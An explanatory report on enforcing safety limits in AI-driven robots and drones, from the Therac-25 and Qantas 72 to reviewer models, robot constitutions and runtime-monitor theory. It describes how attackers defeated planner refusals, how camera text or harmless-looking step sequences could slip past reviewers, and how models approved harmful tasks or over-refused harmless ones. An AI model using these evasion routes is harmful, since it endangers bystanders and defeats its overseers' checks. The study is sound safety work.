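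The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could produce the message at will. Leveson and Turner explain that the fault depended on typing speed. One part of the program read the mode, chose the beam settings and then spent about eight seconds setting magnets. If the operator corrected the mode in that time, another part of the program moved the turntable to match the new entry, but the beam settings still matched the old one. The software appears to have had no check for this mismatch.

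The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, he found that certain ways of editing the entries triggered the error and blew the fuses, and that the machine's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. The same error killed two patients on the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits.

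AECL had received several requests for an independent check by then. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the clinic's consultant recommended a separate sensor to verify the turntable's position, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked for one that November. AECL did not install one. It blamed the overdose on a faulty switch, although it could not establish the cause, and told hospitals that its modifications had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns that December, hospital staff did not believe she had been overdosed, partly because of that claim.

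Engineers guard against such failures with an independent channel, a check that shares no computer, program or sensor with the part it checks. AECL added hardware safeguards against software errors after the 1987 recall. On the inspection drone, an independent channel could be a second small computer that has its own position sensor and can force a landing.

Keeping a backup independent of the software is hard, however. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the case, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that machines still have. A backup can also hide the fault it protects against. Borger's fuses had been blowing since his centre acquired the machine, but nobody traced this to the software until patients had died elsewhere. An integrator should therefore log every command that a guard blocks and find out why the planner issued it.

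### A sound rule with false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, including 12 people seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011) by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

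The aircraft's flight computers had ordered the dive. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack) becomes too large, and the right response is to lower the nose. On this flight the angle was normal, but one of the three units that measure it had begun to send brief false values, or spikes.

The A330 had three units so that it could tolerate a fault in one, and the other two worked normally throughout. The computers compared all three readings and, when the readings agreed, used the average of units 1 and 2. If unit 1 or 2 deviated, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead of the new readings. This filtered out a single spike, but if another came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could treat it as valid.

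If the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 reports 50, the average of units 1 and 2 is 26 degrees, high enough for the computers to command a dive. The median of all three readings is still 2, no matter when the spike occurs. So the way the computers combined the readings mattered as much as the number of sensors.

The investigators concluded that the faulty unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. It sent the result marked as valid. They never established what triggered the fault, which had only three known occurrences in over 128 million hours of operation. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the unit's manufacturer modified the unit's self-test to make it more likely to detect the fault.

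Peer reviews, a formal safety assessment and simulations during development in 1991 and 1992 had missed the problem. The drone's rule z < 40 is easy to test completely, but a guard that stores earlier readings may respond differently to the same number depending on what came before. Testing it completely would mean trying every sequence of readings with every timing, and there are far too many. The flaw caused one such accident in over 28 million flight hours, injuring more than a hundred people. That rate was within the certification limit for an effect of that severity.

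A guard that can move the machine, unlike one that only rejects commands, can steer it into an obstacle because of a faulty sensor reading. Suppose the inspection drone is hovering in the middle of the site, 50 metres from the northern fence, when its satellite receiver wrongly places it 10 metres beyond that fence. The barrier condition with α = 0.5 then requires the drone to fly south at 5 metres a second or more, perhaps into the boiler house. Given the same reading, a guard in the tool would only refuse the next call.

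Redundant sensors help only if they don't all fail for the same reason, as three identical satellite receivers beside a steel roof would. An integrator can combine sensors that work differently, such as a satellite receiver, a camera and a motion sensor, but someone still has to decide in advance which one the guard should use when they disagree. If there are only two sensors, a majority vote can't settle the disagreement.

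### Limits that a pilot can override

The captain of flight 72 pulled back on his sidestick at once. The ATSB found from the flight recorder that the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds and dropped about 150 feet in that time. Less than three minutes later the computers commanded a milder dive, and again his input had no effect for at least two seconds. He was already flying by hand, but switching off the autopilot doesn't remove these protections, according to an ATSB briefing quoted in *Qantas A330 Emergency Landing in Learmonth*, a discussion on a pilots' forum.

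Aircraft designers call a limit *hard* if the pilot cannot override it and *soft* if the pilot can. Airbus's electronically controlled airliners normally have hard limits on angle of attack. On Boeing's 777, the controls become heavier near the limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. With a hard limit, a pilot avoiding a mountain can pull all the way back without working out where the stall begins. A soft limit is better when the computer is wrong and the pilot knows it. The captain had good reason to distrust his data, because his display was fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady.

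The Therac-25 shows the danger of a soft limit. For many faults it only paused, and the operator could resume with one key, up to five times before the machine required a full reset. At Hamilton the display read "no dose" after each pause, so the operator kept pressing the key. Leveson and Turner report that this was standard procedure, since the machine paused so often without harm to anyone. A therapist at another clinic counted about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. An AECL technician later estimated that the Hamilton patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. When the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make the machine stop treatment altogether after such faults, AECL reduced the number of retries from five to three.

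An override is useful only if the person using it has information that the guard lacks and enough time to act on it. The captain had that information but could not act on it for two seconds, while the Hamilton operator could act but had only information from the machine that was wrong. An integrator could reserve the drone's override for someone who can see the aircraft directly and make it expire after one flight. A planner that automatically resends a blocked call is like an operator who keeps pressing the key, so the guard should latch after a few blocks.

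### When stopping is dangerous

Many robots have no equivalent to switching off a radiotherapy machine's beam, which makes the machine safe immediately. A legged robot falls if it loses power, a drone drops if its motors stop, and a car keeps moving towards whatever is in front of it if its planner refuses to steer.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that a guard for a language model should therefore do more than block. Their system, ReGuard, learns both when to intervene and what to do instead. It starts from a margin ℓ, the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, which becomes negative in a collision. The value of a situation is

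V = max over all ways of steering of (the smallest ℓ at any later time).

V is 2 if the best steering would clear every obstacle by 2 metres, and negative if every way of steering ends in a collision. The situations with V ≥ 0 make up the safe set that Hobbs and colleagues define for aircraft. ReGuard scores a move by taking the smaller of the margin just after the move and V for the situation it leads to. If the score is positive, ReGuard allows the move. Otherwise, it substitutes the move with the highest score.

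An ideal guard would compute these quantities exactly, but ReGuard estimates them with a small language model of about 1 billion parameters, trained by trial and error in a simulator. The model reads a text description of the scene, including the distance and direction of each obstacle, and its training score is based on what happened to the car.

In the main test, a simulated car moved at a constant speed among obstacles, and the system could only choose to go straight, left or right. The researchers first let each guard steer the whole way.

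| Guard steering the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard with exact data from the simulator | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the guard with exact data. Its lead over the GPT models is less informative, because they had no training for this task and are now old.

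The researchers then had three other language models drive, with a guard that stepped in only when it predicted danger. For one guard, they retrained LlamaGuard, a classifier that flags unsafe text, to flag unsafe steering. This guard responded to danger by stopping the car. Drives with it had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended when the guard triggered a stop, at which point a real car would still have been moving. The car reached its goal no more often than with no guard.

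Adding a separate recovery policy, a model trained to steer out of danger, hardly helped. LlamaGuard had learned to predict whether the next move would cause a collision, and by the time it predicted one, steering away was often impossible. ReGuard learned detection and recovery together, so it intervened while its own manoeuvres could still work. It had the highest success rate with all three drivers.

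Pandya and colleagues also tested a guard that could only advise the driver, which was another language model. The driver failed in 54.7 per cent of runs without advice and 25.4 per cent with it. When told to follow only advice that seemed urgent, the driver failed in 67.8 per cent of runs without advice and 57.1 per cent with it. In both cases the researchers gave the guard the correct move and tested only whether it could persuade the driver, so a guard that had to work out the move itself would probably do worse.

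ReGuard's main weakness is overconfidence. It detected only 56 per cent of the cases in which its recovery would fail. It also needs a realistic simulator and a definition of failure fixed before training. Because its monitor and fallback are both learned, it has no proof like the one for a verified backup controller. An integrator who can write a braking rule would do better to use it, and keep a learned recovery for situations too complicated for a rule.

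Humanoid robots with legs have the same problem. On 15 September 2026, Oregon-based Agility Robotics unveiled the Digit 5, a humanoid for factories and warehouses that it says can work near people without barriers. Its earlier models had to stay behind barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot detects people nearby, can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, and signals with lights or sounds when it is about to move. Once seated, the robot can lose power without falling.

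Sitting down takes time and working joints, so it does not help if a motor fails mid-step, and a robot that does not detect a person will not sit. Agility says a software-based safety control runs the response. Relying on software need not repeat the Therac-25's mistake, since engineers can build it to the safety-rated standards that apply to robot arms, but the software's independence from the rest of the robot is important. According to the article, legged humanoids remain less predictable, and riskier near people, than similar wheeled robots.

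The general remedy is a fallback action that the integrator has tested under the faults that will trigger it. For the inspection drone, hovering uses up the battery, flying home needs a working position sensor, and landing needs clear ground. Suppose the guard blocks a call when the drone has 90 seconds of battery left and is 60 seconds from its landing pad. It can hover for at most 30 seconds, and less in a headwind, before it has to leave. An integrator who has tested the flight home only with a full battery and a good satellite signal does not know what will happen when the battery is low or the signal is poor.

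Testing cannot find a safe action when none exists. If a motor fails while a drone is above a crowd, the drone may come down on someone whatever its software does. The only protection is a limit that, before the failure, keeps the drone from flying over crowds.

### Limits weakened for cost, speed or convenience

People can also weaken a limit that works. Uber had disabled the factory-fitted automatic braking on the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In 2025, the drone maker DJI replaced its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings.

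A lawsuit alleges that something similar happened at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the complaint in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

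Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. He had also written a safety plan that the company presented to two prospective investors. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that he claims Figure "gutted" the plan the same month it closed a funding round. Kalil's blog post about the complaint, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, lists more specific allegations, including the removal of a certification for the emergency stop and the removal of a physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic".

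Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false, and has promised to discredit them in court. He has asked for a jury trial. News coverage up to early October 2026 appears to report no ruling or settlement, so his allegations remain unproven.

The Therac-25 provides better-documented examples. Operators originally had to type the treatment settings at the console after setting some of them by hand in the treatment room. This let the computer compare the two sets of values. Operators complained that it took too long, and before installing the first machine, AECL changed the software so that pressing return copied the values. Operators could then complete the form by quickly pressing return several times, as happened at Tyler. Leveson and Turner list this among the changes that made the machine easier to use at the expense of safety.

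They recommend recording the reason for each design decision so that nobody undoes it by accident. This is part of *change control*, a procedure that requires anyone altering a limit to state why, repeat the tests and get approval from someone who is not responsible for the schedule. For the inspection drone, it would cover the fence coordinates, the value of α and the version of the language model. It should also cover reused code. AECL reused routines from the Therac-6 and Therac-20 in the Therac-25, which lacked the same interlocks, and code that had been harmless in the earlier machines became lethal. A guard copied from one drone to another needs the same checks as an altered limit, even if it has worked for years.

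Change control prevents accidental and unrecorded changes, but it does not stop managers who understand the risk and accept it, and the person who has to approve a change usually works for them. J. A. Rawlinson, a physicist at the Ontario Cancer Institute, proposed after the accidents that an independent panel should analyse each new type of accelerator before any hospital used it. Such a panel would still depend on the manufacturer for information. After the first overdose at Tyler, Hager asked AECL whether it knew of any others. By his account, AECL's staff said no, although the accident at Hamilton had happened eight months earlier.

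## Limits enforced by the language model

Someone has to write a fixed limit in advance, in terms that a machine can measure. A language model can decline a request that nobody foresaw, before anything moves. An integrator can rely on refusals learned in training, rules in the system prompt, a longer set of rules called a constitution, or a second model that reviews the planner's commands.

### Refusal learned in training

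A model that has only learned to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse. To add one, developers collect pairs of replies to the same request, record which reply people prefer, and use these records to train a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score r. They then train the language model to produce replies with higher scores. A common version of this method also penalises the model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case it gives

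new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model was four times as likely to issue a dangerous tool call as to refuse, and the refusal scores 6β higher. Training multiplies the odds of the call by e^(−6), or about 0.0025, so the model now issues it about once in 100 tries. A bigger difference in score makes the call rarer, but no finite difference makes it impossible.

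According to the report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's robot models inherit the safety policies of the general Gemini models, which cover hate speech, sexually explicit material and personal data. These policies concern text that is harmful in almost any setting. They do not cover an ordinary instruction such as "close the lid", which is dangerous only if someone's hand is in the way, so developers have to train for physical hazards separately.

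The planner can refuse only while writing a reply, based on what the host has sent it, so it cannot respond to a change in the scene until the host runs it again. The limit is also not written out anywhere that the integrator can read or edit it.

### Rules in the system prompt

An integrator can add a limit such as "stay at least 10 metres from people" by writing it into the system prompt, without training the model. Such a limit has the weaknesses identified by comparison with Anderson's reference monitor, and the planner may also misapply the rule even when nobody is trying to get round it.

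*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) is a benchmark that uses five safety rules based on ISO standards to test language models that direct a humanoid robot working beside a person. When a rule required the robot to slow down, most of the models failed to work out the correct speed. Slowing down in proportion to the danger requires a number rather than the yes-or-no decision needed for a stop. The paper recommends that code outside the model enforce the speed rule and the rules with clear triggers. It also recommends a watchdog, a program that intervenes when another program runs too long, to stop planners that keep issuing tool calls without finishing. Only the tests using written scenarios have complete results. The simulations were preliminary, and the tests on a physical robot were still under way.

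Training can make a model better at following such rules. *ASIMOV Benchmark v2* describes a method that teaches models to write out their reasoning about the limits set in the system prompt. The paper reports that this method achieved the best results so far in tests of whether a model follows those limits.

### Constitutions for robots

A robot constitution is also text in the prompt, but it is meant to cover a robot's behaviour in general. (Anthropic's "constitutional AI" uses such a document mainly in training, where a model criticises and revises its own answers against the document's principles.) An early example is *AutoRT* (2024), a Google DeepMind system in which a large model proposed tasks for a group of robots gathering training data. Its developers put a constitution in the prompt and had the model check its own proposals against it. They wrote the rules by hand, which limited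 how many rare hazards the rules could cover.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) generated rules from data. They used pictures from cameras mounted on robots or worn by people in homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote harmful and harmless instructions for the new scene, and rules against the harmful ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

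The same process produced a test called ASIMOV. A typical question describes a robot's job and surroundings, often with a picture, and the model must judge whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the prompt includes a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The score is the share of answers that match people's judgements. One part of the test has no pictures and draws on 338,265 injuries that US emergency departments recorded in 2023.

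Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. They repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad but still follow its constitution. Guessing would score about 50 per cent on the test.

| Constitution in the prompt | Length in characters | Normal score | Score with values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
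| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the two scores in the last row. In the normal condition, the constitution in that row scored only four points higher than no constitution. Some of this gain may come from the difference in questions, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer one. Some of it is probably also luck, because this constitution was chosen as the best of 339 candidates.

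Constitutions made far more difference when the model's own values were reversed, especially if the constitutions were long and specific. A model can apply a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" without any concept of good or bad. But a geofence can enforce that rule without a model, so some of the rules that work best when a model is compromised belong in code. The longest constitution in the table is about as long as a short novel, which slows down every reply.

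The team amended constitutions automatically by having a model generate a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, then reword the rule to cover it. For instance, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop it performing life-saving surgery, so the model added a duty to minimise harm. Five rounds raised one set of 32 rules from an average of 68.7 per cent to 80.6 per cent. The same process lowered Asimov's laws from 75.1 per cent to 68.3 per cent, so an integrator would have to retest after every amendment.

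On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.7 per cent without a constitution, 94.7 per cent with six generated rules and 87.6 per cent with Asimov's laws. People had labelled only 163 answers in this part of the test, so the drop with Asimov's laws amounts to three or four answers and may be due to chance.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model checks the planner's command before the machine carries it out. It can have a prompt that users cannot edit, and it can receive camera images directly. Sermanet and colleagues propose placing such a reviewer in a separate, protected module between the planner and the controller. They tested the check but did not build the whole module.

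The test used seven dangerous driving commands from an earlier study in which attackers had defeated the planner's refusals, including commands to hit a pedestrian and to drive off a bridge. A reviewer with no constitution and no special prompting caught five of the seven. With better prompts, or with some of the constitutions, it caught all seven. This is encouraging but weak evidence. A reviewer that missed a third of such commands would still catch all seven about 6 per cent of the time. The set contained no harmless commands, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

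A reviewer stops more harmful commands when it does not make the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose the planner issues a harmful command in 10 per cent of difficult cases, and the reviewer would fail to recognise a harmful command in 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, harmful commands get through in 1 per cent of these cases. If both are copies of one model that misjudges the same scenes, the figure could be close to 10 per cent.

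A single review before the machine moves, like the planner's original plan, can't account for later changes in the scene. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, lists one system, SafeGate, that screens commands first and then monitors the task while the robot performs it. However, repeated review by a large model takes time, and the machine keeps moving during each review.

### Gemini Robotics: results and terms

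Google DeepMind has used questions like ASIMOV's to train its robot models as well as to test them. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that the company trained Gemini Robotics-ER, its model for planning and understanding scenes, this way. The model performed about as well on the tests as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, so the extra training does not seem to have made a large difference.

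ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark, came out with Gemini Robotics 1.5 and added videos and questions about physical limits. In an example from Google DeepMind, the model analyzed a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identified the risk of electric shock, and gave 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene.

The newest version is from 30 July 2026. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) call it Google's safest model and report "significant gains" in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their tests, it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind (2026) also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that measures whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain.

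These are the developer's own evaluations. In one, Gemini Robotics ER 2 had to find the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 1.5 metres in that time. The test did not measure how fast the model detects people, but an integrator who relied on the model to stop a robot would need a wide safety margin.

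Google DeepMind does not offer the model as a safety device. It writes that the function that stops work when a person enters the area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It tells prospective testers that it has not tried the models on every make of robot, and adds, "It's your responsibility to use our models (and any equipment) safely and appropriately."

The formal terms are stricter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a model card from April 2026 that sets out the model's uses and limits, forbids "safety-critical applications or work". The card lists healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) repeats the ban. Read literally, the ban covers many places where a strong robot would work near people.

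Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its announcement of the first Gemini Robotics models that developers can connect the planner to low-level controllers that avoid collisions and limit contact forces. Each robot needs its own controllers, which someone has to build or choose.

### Harmful tasks that models approved

Researchers at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham tested models with 31 harmful tasks that a robot should refuse, including theft, blackmail and taking away a person's mobility aid (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, 2024). They told the model that it controlled a robot with arms and asked it to rate how feasible each task was. In one version of the prompt, they also asked whether the task was acceptable. They described the tasks in terms of people's appearance,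 objects to move and facts to send, without naming the kind of abuse.

Every model failed. The instructions that models accepted included removing people's mobility aids and sexual predation. A model failed if it approved even one harmful task or rated even one impossible task as feasible, such as sorting people into criminals and non-criminals by their appearance. Azeem and colleagues compare this rule to aircraft testing, where a design is treated as unsafe if a critical part fails in the first few tests.

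The rule is so strict that a model with a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving each harmful task would still fail a run of 31 tasks about 27 per cent of the time. A failure therefore shows that a model sometimes approves harmful tasks, but not how often. Rating tasks in a table also differs from issuing tool calls, so a model might refuse to carry out a task it approved in the table, or carry out one it rejected.

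The team separately tested GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for discrimination. In the role of a security patrol, Mistral 7B assigned a probability of at least 0.7 to rating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high risk. GPT-3.5 gave blind and mute people low trustworthiness ratings for working together. If an integrator lets a model decide which requests are suspicious, the decision may depend on who makes the request, and limits on speed or position would not detect this.

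Both models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to planners in 2026. The newer benchmarks measure different things from the 31 tasks, which concern people who want to use a robot to harm others. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* covers workplace safety rules, and ASIMOV-Agentic covers unsafe tool calls.

### Why chatbot training does not carry over

Robey and colleagues argued in *Science Robotics* in April 2026 that better training for chatbots would not be enough to fix this. As GRASP Lab summarises the argument, a chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous wherever it comes from, but for a robot the danger depends on the scene, as in the kettle example. A robot's mistakes may also be irreversible, whereas a reader can often ignore a chatbot's bad answer.

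*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) applies the same idea in a benchmark for vision-language-action models. It argues that risk often depends on where the hazards are, how much clearance there is and whether earlier steps are complete. The benchmark therefore varies the scene, the wording and the camera image separately across 66 basic scenarios. A test that varied only the wording could give a good score to a model that did not use the camera image.

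Robey and colleagues propose that developers give models clearer rules, such as constitutions in the system prompt, train them on data that includes safety information, and put checks at several stages of the system so that one failure does not compromise everything. Rules and training both depend on the model responding to them correctly, so of these safeguards, only checks outside the model could still work when it responds incorrectly.

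### The case for relying on a model

Some commands differ only in their purpose. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, someone tells a robot to pick up a chainsaw and cut the leg off a table. This is right for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure and wrong for a robot butler clearing the dinner table, though the motion and force could be identical.

A language model can also respond to hazards that nobody listed. The injury records behind ASIMOV include a child who swallowed dye that her mother had mistaken for something else, and a man who stepped on a nail. Nobody could write a rule for each of the hundreds of thousands of cases, and many involve objects that a guard's sensors cannot identify. A language model has learned about a great many of these objects from text. With no added rules, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave the same answer as people on about 90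 per cent of the injury questions.

A language model can explain why it refuses an instruction, which lets an operator check whether the objection makes sense, and it can suggest an alternative. When Sermanet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro an instruction for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on, it flagged the fire hazard, cited the relevant rule and suggested turning the stove off first. A model can also respond to an unclear request with a question, which may avoid both a dangerous action and an unnecessary refusal.

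These advantages are greatest in homes and hospitals, where objects and people vary too much for anyone to write a complete list of rules. They also apply to limits concerning privacy or consent, which the machine's position and speed do not show.

### Where refusal fails

The most common failure in daily use may be refusing a harmless request. In a live test over a video call, the reviewer built by Sermanet and colleagues correctly allowed a knife to cut a banana and objected when a hand was on the chopping board. Another time, it refused to allow the banana to be cut, citing a rule in its constitution about protecting fragile items. An integrator could use that citation to find and amend the rule. But such explanations are also generated text, and the stated reason may not be what produced the answer.

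Even a fairly accurate reviewer blocks many harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 requests are harmful and the reviewer judges 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It blocks 9 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, or 111 false blocks for every correct one. Azeem and colleagues count the refusal of an acceptable task as safe, which suits a robot that does no harm by staying still. But a care robot can do harm by refusing to bring someone their medicine.

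People can also disguise a request. GRASP Lab reports that attackers have induced a model to deliver an explosive device with a robot, despite the manufacturer's guardrails. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists unstable planning under such attacks among the field's overlooked problems. A planner that cannot see or weigh a package depends on what the user says is in it. Sermanet and colleagues excluded the text-only robots in the earlier attack study from their own test because no constitution could have exposed a false description.

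A camera gives the model independent evidence, but it also gives other people a way to influence the model, which may treat words on a sign or label as an instruction. Sermanet and colleagues warn that a constitution is not enough unless the system can trust its camera input. They suggest marking where the planner's output starts and ends to protect their reviewer from instructions hidden in it, but these markers do not protect against words in the picture. An integrator could give the reviewer only the command and measured positions. This would remove the planted text, but the reviewer could no longer see a hand on a chopping board.

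A harmful plan can also consist of harmless steps. ASIMOV's questions mostly concern one instruction in one situation, and a reviewer that checks commands one at a time has the same limitation. Suppose someone asks the inspection drone to photograph the site gate every hour, every evening for a week. Each flight stays inside the fence and below the height limit and is reasonable on its own, but together the photographs show when the night watchman leaves. The reviewer would need a record of the earlier flights to notice the pattern. It would then have to decide whether the person was planning a burglary or checking that the gate was locked.

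## What a fixed rule can and cannot express

The earlier kettle example comes from a June 2026 article by Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford. A guard that measured only tilt and flow could not distinguish pouring into a mug from pouring onto a child's hand, however precise its measurements.

To distinguish them, the guard would have to detect what is under the spout. A scale beneath the mug could confirm that the mug gets heavier as the kettle gets lighter, but it would reveal a hand in the stream only after some water had missed the mug. A light beam across the top of the mug would detect a hand before the pour, but it would also detect a spoon. A camera with hand-recognition software can tell the two apart. A drinks machine can manage with the scale and the beam because the mug always stands in the same place, but a kitchen robot has to pour wherever someone left the mug.

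### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Even with better sensors, a guard could not enforce some rules. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Anderson's reference monitor is one example, and a guard that can only allow a planner's commands or halt the machine is another.

Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", which computer scientists call *safety properties*. It cannot enforce a rule of the form "this good thing eventually happens", a *liveness property*, because it has a record only of what the program has done so far. If a sequence of steps breaks an enforceable rule, it does so at some particular step, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair the violation.

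The rule "Never enter the zone" meets this condition. A robot breaks the rule at the step that crosses the boundary, and leaving does not undo the entry. A guard can therefore block that step, as long as the robot still has room to stop.

A guard that works by halting the robot cannot enforce the rule "Always bring the patient her medicine." A robot that has not yet delivered the medicine could still do so later, so there is no moment at which it has broken the rule. Halting it for being slow would only prevent the delivery. Schneider gives a commercial example, in which a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken a payment to do anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a guard could forbid the robot to do anything with the medicine except carry it to the patient, but the robot could stand still without breaking that rule.

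A deadline does not solve the problem. "The medicine must arrive by eight o'clock" counts as a safety property because it has a definite moment of failure, but a monitor cannot prevent that failure by stopping something, because it cannot stop time. Schneider notes that a monitor could enforce a deadline counted in the program's own steps by halting the program before the last step, but halting the program would not deliver the medicine.

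Other rules depend on more than one sequence of events. Suppose the inspection drone's photographs must not reveal when the night watchman leaves. Checking this requires knowing how the photographs would have differed if he had left at another time, which the record of a single flight does not include. Schneider points out that monitors handle such rules by enforcing stricter ones, such as a ban on photographing the gate after dusk. A stricter rule always protects against the original harm, but it can also forbid harmless acts, and the strictest possible rule forbids every act.

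Two guards in series enforce both rules, so an integrator can write several simple rules instead of one complicated rule. But guards can only remove possible actions, so adding more of them can't make a robot do something it should, such as delivering medicine.

### Monitors that edit commands

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also hold back a program's actions and insert its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call this kind of monitor an *edit automaton* in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). It stores the program's actions while letting the program run as if they had been carried out, then releases them once the whole sequence obeys the rule.

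One example is a rule that any program that acts must eventually record an audit. The monitor holds every action until the audit entry appears, then releases them all. If the entry never appears, the monitor releases nothing, so the program has done nothing and the rule is still satisfied. A monitor that could only stop the program could not enforce this "eventually" rule.

The method works only if there are moments when no required action is outstanding. Suppose a hospital robot must eventually close every medicine drawer it opens. With one drawer, a monitor can hold the opening action until the closing action arrives, then release both. With several, the robot might open drawers 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every drawer, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release the stored actions.

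A guard can enforce "never enter the zone" without these mechanisms, although filters based on barrier functions edit commands to keep a machine inside a boundary. In the medicine example, a guard could hold back the command to take a dose from the cabinet until the planner had also issued the command to deliver it. This works if the planner writes its whole plan in advance. If the planner waits for a camera image of the dose in the gripper before it issues the second command, the guard cannot simulate the pickup. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in software, where a monitor cannot simulate sending an email and then wait for the reply.

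The guard could instead insert a delivery command at a quarter to eight if the planner had not issued one. But the robot would still have to find the patient, grip the medicine and get through the ward door. A guard that could ensure all this would be a second robot controller, as complicated as the first. It would be more useful for the guard to message a nurse, who can deliver the medicine.

Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that when actions cannot be undone, a gate that must decide before each action can enforce strictly fewer rules than an edit automaton. The proof concerns software agents, and its example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate cannot recall a payment it has let through, and if it blocks payments, it also stops those that a confirmation would have followed. Allowing the gate to substitute one action for another does not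 let it enforce more rules. Many robot actions, such as pouring water or giving someone a tablet, are also irreversible.

Blocking bad steps does not ensure that a robot completes its task safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents, reports that the guarantees from runtime monitors cover only one step or a short sequence of steps. It finds that no current system can reliably ensure, at scale, that a series of safe actions adds up to a safely completed task.

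### Three groups of rules

A guard can apply some prohibitions with a simple sensor, while others require extensive knowledge of the scene. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, distinguish physical safety, which means avoiding a defined set of physical states, from semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and how people use them. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum because semantic mistakes also have physical consequences, often after a longer delay.

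Integrators can usefully sort orders by what a guard must establish before applying them. Two of the orders below, on blueberries and on cleaning agents, come from examples by Sinha and colleagues.

| Group | Order | What the guard has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantities | Never enter the marked zone | The robot's position |
| Measurable quantities | Never press harder than 100 newtons | The force at the gripper |
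| Measurable quantities | Never give a patient more than four doses in a day | The number and times of earlier doses |
| Recognition of objects and people | Never pour boiling water on a hand | Whether a hand is under the spout |
| Recognition of objects and people | Never give a one-year-old an uncut blueberry | What the fruit is and how old the child is |
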